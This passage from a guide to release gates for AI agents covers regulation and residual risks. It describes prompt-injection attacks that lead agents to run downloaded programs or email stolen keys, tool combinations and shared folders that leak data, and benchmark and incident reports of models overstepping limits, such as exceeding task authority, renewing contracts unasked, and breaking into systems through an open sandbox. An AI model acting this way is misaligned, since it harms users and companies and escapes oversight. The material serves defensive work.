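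| EU AI Act, Articles 3(23) and 43(4) | Yes, but these duties don't apply yet | Mainly providers of high-risk AI systems | A new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" |
| US rules on predetermined change control plans | The law is binding; the plan is optional | Makers of medical devices | No new submission for a change that follows an authorised plan |

#### Singapore's framework

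IMDA added its section on change management in May 2026, after more than 60 companies gave feedback on the previous version. The agency says that small changes can have large effects as a system becomes more complex, and suggests that organisations consider two measures.

The first is to define what triggers a review. IMDA lists technical triggers, such as a new model or a modified tool; changes in the agent's surroundings, such as a different business context; performance triggers, such as unusual behaviour; and new legal requirements. A release gate covers only the technical triggers. For example, if the company starts selling to hospitals, its support agent will receive more sensitive messages even though nobody has released a new version.

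The second is to sort changes by risk. Minor changes, such as prompt refinements, may get a lighter review. Material changes, such as a new model or more autonomy, may need a full governance review. Critical changes, which affect high-stakes decisions, may need an immediate new risk assessment. Version 2 of the support agent would need at least the full review, because it has a new model and now sends its emails without waiting for a person.

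Treating every prompt edit as minor is risky, given how much one sentence about scope changed GPT-6 Astra's conduct in AISI's tests. Organisations using IMDA's categories should at least run behavioural tests before giving a prompt edit the lighter review.

#### The EU's "substantial modification"

The EU AI Act, a law from 2024, applies many of its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must carry out a conformity assessment before the system goes on the market or into use. This is a check against the Act's requirements, which include accuracy, cybersecurity, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which Article 3(23) defines roughly as follows:

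```text
substantial modification =
    the initial assessment didn't foresee or plan the change
    AND (the change affects compliance with the requirements
         OR it alters the system's intended purpose)
```

Whether a change is substantial under the Act is a separate question from whether it widens an agent's authority. Giving an agent that ranks job applicants a tool for booking meeting rooms widens its authority, but the change probably isn't substantial. Only replacing its model with one that ranks applicants less accurately could affect compliance, even though the agent's authority stays the same. Removing the recruiter who checks its rankings would probably widen its authority and also be substantial, because the Act requires effective human oversight. The provider can use a profile comparison to find changes to examine, but someone has to make the legal judgement.

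Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after release don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. That documentation must also explain how the system will continue to meet the requirements. Most agents don't retrain themselves, and it is unclear whether saving notes would count as learning. But the Act's general definition of a substantial change also excludes changes foreseen or planned in the initial assessment, so a provider of an ordinary agent may be able to plan some changes too. This resembles Zhang and Zhang's list of changes that can be made without invalidating an approval.

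For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including recruitment and credit, the provider carries out the new assessment itself, without an outside body. Under Article 25, a company that buys a high-risk agent and substantially modifies it becomes its provider, with all of a provider's obligations, if the agent remains high-risk. A customer that adds its own tools to a purchased recruitment agent therefore has a strong reason to track its changes.

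These duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

Article 17 is the closest the Act comes to requiring a release gate. It requires a provider's quality management system to include procedures for managing modifications. A profile comparison could be one of those procedures, but so could a monthly committee review. A good result on a technical check doesn't prove compliance, as Naik and colleagues also say of AgentStripes. The support agent in this example probably isn't high-risk, so its owner wouldn't need a new conformity assessment before letting it issue refunds. Other laws, such as those on data protection, would still apply when it started to read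 payment records.

#### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers makers of medical devices a more developed form of advance approval. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another review.

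The FDA's final guidance on planned changes to AI-enabled devices, issued in December 2024, recommends that a manufacturer's plan have three parts: a description of the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that looks for strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from other scanners and release the new version only if it still finds a stated share of strokes. If an update misses the agreed criteria, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release it.

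This is close to a behavioural release gate whose thresholds a regulator has reviewed in advance. It covers much narrower changes than developers commonly make to agents, because the modified device must stay within its intended use. A plan could cover retraining the stroke software, but not extending it to a new use such as prescribing drugs.

The FDA's guidance isn't binding, and a manufacturer can submit each significant change separately instead of using a plan. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can skip a new submission only for changes that follow it. The plan specifies the tests and their acceptance criteria, but the manufacturer decides whether a pipeline or a person checks the results.

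## What can still go wrong when a version matches its approved profile?

The support agent can still do harm with the access it already has, even if its profile is accurate, the comparison finds no widening change and the behavioural tests pass. Some of the risks depend on things that a list of tools doesn't show.

### One tool that can do almost anything

A single entry in the tool list can cover an open-ended set of actions. A tool for reading tickets does one job, but a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a web browser or a code runner does whatever the agent tells it to.

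Suppose the support team adds a code runner so that the agent can calculate partial refunds, and a reviewer approves it as a kind of calculator. The tool can also delete files, download software and use any password stored on the same machine. If the payment provider's key is in a settings file there, the agent can pay refunds without a refund tool. Later comparisons won't reveal this, because the code runner is already in the approved profile.

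An attacker can exploit an agent's approved capabilities without access to the company's systems. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) describes a coding assistant with a web browser and a shell. A user asks it to find a popular project and set it up, but an attacker has added a line to the project's instructions that tells AI systems to download and run a program. The assistant may treat that line as part of the job. Browsing and running commands are both approved, so its profile would not have changed.

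Listing every command the agent may run is rarely practical. The profile can instead limit what the tool can reach. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends controls on files, network connections and running programs, and warns that a shell with unrestricted outbound access can bypass higher-level controls. An entry for the code runner might look like this:

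```yaml
- name: run_code
  network: none
  files: one temporary folder per ticket
  credentials: none
  time_limit: 30 seconds
```

With these limits enforced, the tool is close to the calculator the reviewer had in mind. The gate can also compare the limits between versions. If a later version lets the code runner contact one website, that is a widening change even though the list of tools is the same.

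The reviewer also needs a way to judge a tool when nobody can list everything it could do. OpenAI suggests looking for the most serious outcome the agent could complete before someone or something else has to make a decision. For the code runner, that might be a wrong refund amount in a draft with the limits in place, or a deleted customer database without them.

A browser is harder to contain because it needs a network connection to be useful. The team can restrict it to certain sites, but many sites accept messages and uploads. Even a request to read a page can carry data out, since the agent can put a customer's phone number in the web address. Keeping private data away from the browser may therefore be safer than trying to block every route by which data could leave.

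### Tools that are safe alone but not together

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", identifies three properties that together let an attacker steal data from an agent: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can influence, and a way to communicate with the outside world. He explains that language models can't reliably tell their operator's instructions from instructions in the text they read, so an attacker can write a message that tells the agent to collect private data and send it out.

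Counting servers or tools won't always reveal the problem. Willison gives the example of GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues written by strangers, read private code and create pull requests that exposed that code. Adding this one server to a configuration file gave an agent all three abilities.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. An agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

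- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can access private data or sensitive systems.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

If the agent needs all three, it shouldn't work without supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's rule is broader than Willison's because C includes changes inside the company. An agent that deletes records on a stranger's instructions breaks Meta's rule even if no data leaves the company.

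Version 1 of the support agent has A and B because it reads strangers' messages and customers' contact details, but a person checks its drafts before sending them. Version 2 sends email by itself, so it has all three. A much smaller change could have the same effect, such as giving version 1 a tool that opens links in customers' messages. The tool only reads web pages, so a reviewer might call it low-risk, but an attacker could receive another customer's details through the link's address.

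A gate can catch this by labelling every tool and credential, then checking the whole agent:

```text
agent's properties = all the labels of its tools and credentials

if A, B and C are all present
and no independent approval covers the actions under C:
    stop the release
```

Meta warns that its rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a design can still fail if someone approves a warning without reading it. The rule also lets an agent change properties during a session. For example, an agent could browse the web, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening private files. A static check would detect all three properties and block this design unless the profile records the switch and other software enforces it. The order of individual tool calls can also matter. In one *ToolGuardian* example, a database query and a GitHub project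 update are each acceptable, but the system blocks the update after the query because database records would leave the organisation.

#### Why reviewers can't check every combination

With *n* tools, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 sets of three:

| Tools | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 32 | 496 | 4,960 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |

Adding an eleventh tool creates 10 new pairs and 45 new triples, so a reviewer who looks only at the new tool misses most of the new combinations. The labels avoid this growth because a team labels each tool once and the gate combines the labels.

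Checking tools only in pairs can also miss conflicts. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three tools and three parts of a network. The first tool may run in parts A and B, the second in B and C, and the third in A and C. Every pair of tools has a part in common, but no part allows all three.

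One system combines the tools' security policies before a session starts and keeps the strictest limit of each kind, so adding a tool can never relax the combined policy. In the default mode, every tool must have clearance for the most sensitive data in the session. A looser mode lets a tool without that clearance handle the data, but the result keeps the sensitive label. Both modes reject any combination of confidential data and a tool that can send data outside.

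The researchers tested 16 policies covering 32 tools. The default mode blocked 79.2% of policy pairs and 95.5% of triples, while the looser mode blocked 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of triples. These figures don't show how many of the blocked combinations were dangerous. If the company labels contact details as confidential, both modes would reject an agent that reads them and sends email, even if every email goes to the right customer.

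#### How common are dangerous combinations?

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers and found that 1,062 tools (8.7%) and 370 servers (27.2%) could be used in an attack that chains legitimate tools to leak private data. In the paper's example, an attacker hides instructions in a social media post. An agent searching for posts reads the instructions, opens a local file that contains access keys and emails its contents to the attacker. The user still gets the expected search results and may notice nothing.

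Those counts cover tools that could help an attacker, not complete attacks on real companies. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring what a combination check would find. The study took 651 skills that each passed a security check alone and compared all 211,575 possible pairs with ten forbidden patterns, such as reading files and sending data over the network. Its scanner flagged 22.25% of the pairs.

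Most of the flags were false alarms. Two language models and a person reviewed a sample of 200 matches between a pair and a pattern, and the person made the final decision. After weighting by how common each pattern was, 18.2% of the matches were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). Under a further assumption, the researchers estimate that about 4% of all pairs are risky. An agent with ten such skills has 45 pairs, so the scanner would flag about ten, of which about two would deserve attention.

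Whether an agent uses a dangerous combination of skills depends heavily on its model. When Wang and colleagues directly asked agents to download and run a file, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the download command in all 39 trials and went on to run the file in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a separate control, models complied most often with no skills installed, so the pair of skills wasn't what made them comply. A new model could therefore start using a dangerous combination that has been in the approved profile for months, so the team should test each new model with such combinations.

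### Approved access, but not for this task

An agent can also exceed its authority without an attacker. OpenAI describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that a document-signing subscription is about to end. The agent tries to renew it so that invoices don't stop. The vendor and the amount may both be within its limits, but nobody has asked it to commit the company to a new contract. A profile comparison can't detect the problem, because the payment tool and its limit haven't changed.

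Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, tested this kind of behaviour. By "authorization drift" they mean actions that go beyond what a task permits, whereas drift elsewhere on this subject usually means an unapproved change to the agent. Their benchmark covers four types, illustrated here with the support agent:

| Type | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
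| Data | Accesses data the task doesn't permit | Searches other customers' tickets to improve one reply |
| Tool | Uses a tool outside the task's limits | Issues a refund when asked only to explain the refund policy |
| Scope | Goes beyond the requested goal | Drafts apologies to everyone with a similar complaint |
| Time | Continues after it should have stopped | Keeps working on a ticket after finishing the reply |

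The benchmark has 648 tasks in seven areas, including finance, security and office work. Each task has an acceptable way to finish and a tempting shortcut. In one example, an agent has to draft a follow-up email and already has the contact record it needs. It can make the email more personal by searching private customer records and a manager's mailbox. Earlier tool results contain hints that this information would be useful, but no instruction to fetch it.

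Cao and colleagues tested 13 models. A language model judged whether each agent completed its task, while fixed rules compared its tool calls with a list of violations. Results for seven of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Completed the task | Exceeded its authority | Completed it within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
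| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 70.7% | 38.9% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The models that completed the most tasks also exceeded their authority most often. Ministral-3-14B completed fewer tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it completed far more of them within the limits. Llama-4-Maverick's low rate of violations is less impressive because it failed most tasks. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the largest Qwen model exceeded its authority less often than any smaller one.

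The researchers designed every task to be tempting, so the 57% rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded its authority does not predict how often a support agent running on it will do so across all its work. The automatic check accepted a task only if the trial models took one of the planned shortcuts in at least two of eight runs. One of the two trial models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, later had the highest rate of violations, and this selection may have raised its rate. The researchers call the benchmark a stress test. They tested no OpenAI or Google models.

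Some tasks may have made a violation unavoidable. Of the tasks that could be analysed, at least one model completed 86.18% without exceeding its authority, which is good evidence that most had an acceptable solution. But a person who examined 20 tasks judged the acceptable route workable in only 70% of them. The comparison between models is therefore more informative than the exact rates.

For nearly every model, the most common violation was accessing too much data, usually early in a run while the agent was gathering information. Scope and time violations mostly came in the second half. Cao and colleagues suggest limiting early searches and checking later whether the agent has already finished. A setup with separate planning and execution steps reduced Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's violations from 61% to 8%, but it also made the agent much less useful. Among runs without a violation, its success rate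 fell from 94% to 23%.

A release gate can reduce the damage by keeping the approved profile narrow. The support agent can't search a manager's mailbox if its login doesn't give it access. For each task in the ticket system, the company could issue a short-lived credential that covers only the relevant customer's records. The behavioural tests can then count attempts to read anything else. Some violations will remain, because the agent can still read that customer's records without a good reason.

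### When several agents can do more together

Two agents can each match their profile while together doing something nobody has approved. Suppose version 1 of the support agent, which can read private tickets but can't publish, can also write notes on common complaints to a shared folder. A marketing agent that can't read tickets reads the folder and publishes articles on the company's website. If a customer's message tricks the support agent into copying private details into its notes, the marketing agent may publish them.

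Zhou considers a related attack, in which two agents combine low-level credentials to reach something that requires a higher level. Zhou proposes checking each agent separately and allowing authority only to shrink as one agent delegates to another. This should stop the agents from gaining a credential that neither has. It doesn't stop the leak in the example, because each agent uses only its own credentials and the private data passes through a folder both are allowed to use.

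*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* identifies "aggregation bounds", limits on the combined effect of actions that are each permitted, as one of the field's main unresolved gaps. It adds that agents working under another agent may have their own memories, credentials and hidden prompts, and that authority can drift in any of them. The benchmark by Cao and colleagues doesn't test these situations, so its results can't show how common they are.

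A gate could catch some of these problems by checking a group of agents together instead of one alone. The company would record where each agent can write and which other agents read from there. When a new version can write to a new place, the gate would follow those links and apply the rule on combinations to every route from untrusted input and private data to an outside action. It would also need to repeat the check when an agent that reads from there changes. For example, if the marketing agent gains permission to publish without review, the support agent becomes more dangerous even though its own profile is the same.

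This works best for a few agents with clear connections. If 26 agents share one chat system, as a company's agents easily could, nearly every private record has a possible route to every outside action, so the gate would flag almost everything. A better defence would be to separate the channels or check what enters them, because a more detailed comparison can't make an open channel safe.

### When the environment isn't what the profile describes

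A profile can misdescribe the environment a tool runs in as well as the tool itself. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left access open and the models broke into real organisations' systems.

The same problem could affect the support agent's code runner. Its profile might correctly show "network: none" as the approved limit while the server allows every connection. The entries in the old and new profiles would be identical, so the new version would pass the comparison.

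The pipeline should therefore test the boundary from inside the agent's environment. For the code runner, it could try to contact a harmless server that belongs to the company, open a file outside the temporary folder and use a test credential that it shouldn't have. The release should stop if any of these attempts succeeds. The pipeline should repeat the tests in the live environment, since the server that receives customers' messages may be configured differently from the test server. OpenAI also recommends testing controls at the boundary they are meant to enforce, using both normal requests and attempts to bypass them.

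These tests can't cover every route. For example, a server may block ordinary web traffic but still send data through an internal program that has internet access. The tests would catch a simple open connection, though, and a team can automate them once and run them before every release.

### What the gate costs

Every extra check produces some false alarms, and combination checks could produce many. In the sample from Wang and colleagues, about four in five matches weren't real risks. Some may be easy to dismiss, but they still take time, and tired reviewers are more likely to dismiss a real risk. A team could reduce false alarms by starting with a few combinations that would cause serious harm, such as private data with unsupervised email, instead of blocking every pattern it can think of.

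Holding back a new version can leave a security problem unfixed or let the agent keep giving customers wrong answers. The team can limit this risk by releasing the fix separately from any change that gives the agent new authority. OpenAI warns that people may turn to less governed alternatives when controls make legitimate work difficult. For example, an employee who can't get a tool approved might bypass the release gate by connecting a personal agent to the company's documents.

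The approval process can also encourage teams to request permissions before they need them. Suppose the support team expects to need access to invoices in March, refunds in June and automatic email in September. Each request could take two weeks and might fail. If the team asks for all three in January, it avoids three later reviews, and holding unused permissions has almost no downside for the team.

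Once the head of finance and the other owners agree, the approved profile covers everything, so later releases match it and pass without another decision. The gate is working correctly, but the company has lost the chance to judge each change when the team understands how it will work. An attacker who takes control of the agent in January may also be able to use permissions that the team doesn't need until September. Nobody seems to have published figures on how often teams get permissions approved before they need them.

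A company could make narrow requests the easier choice by deciding small changes within a day, requiring a current use for each permission, and removing permissions that the agent hasn't used for three months. Some rare but legitimate jobs would then need a new approval. For temporary projects, time-limited access works well, and OpenAI prefers it to a permanent expansion. If the team will probably need more authority later, such as the ability to issue refunds, a ceiling like Zhang and Zhang's can include that authority but keep it off until the team shows that the safeguards are ready.

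### False assurance, or less to watch?

A gate may make people less careful, because a manager who sees "passed" may assume that the agent is safe and cut back on monitoring. A clean result can also mean that the tool didn't recognise the problem. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested a scanner on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. When it checked the servers' code without running them, the scanner detected both servers written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript, because it couldn't analyse that language properly. Running the servers in a sandbox revealed all nine. A team that relied on the first scan alone could have approved seven vulnerable servers.

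A gate can't judge every email or search, but it is still valuable because it reduces the number of things other controls have to watch. If the code runner has no network connection or credentials, the security team can spend less time looking for stolen data in its traffic and more time checking the agent's emails. If the agent can't read payment records, no prompt injection can make it collect them directly.

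That reply is convincing only for limits that something enforces. If the profile merely describes the code runner as offline, watching its network traffic less closely makes the company less safe. A pass should therefore come with a short list of the limits the pipeline tested, the parts it couldn't inspect, and the risks that still need monitoring. For the support agent, those risks might include searches through unrelated tickets, private details in drafts, and notes that other agents can read.
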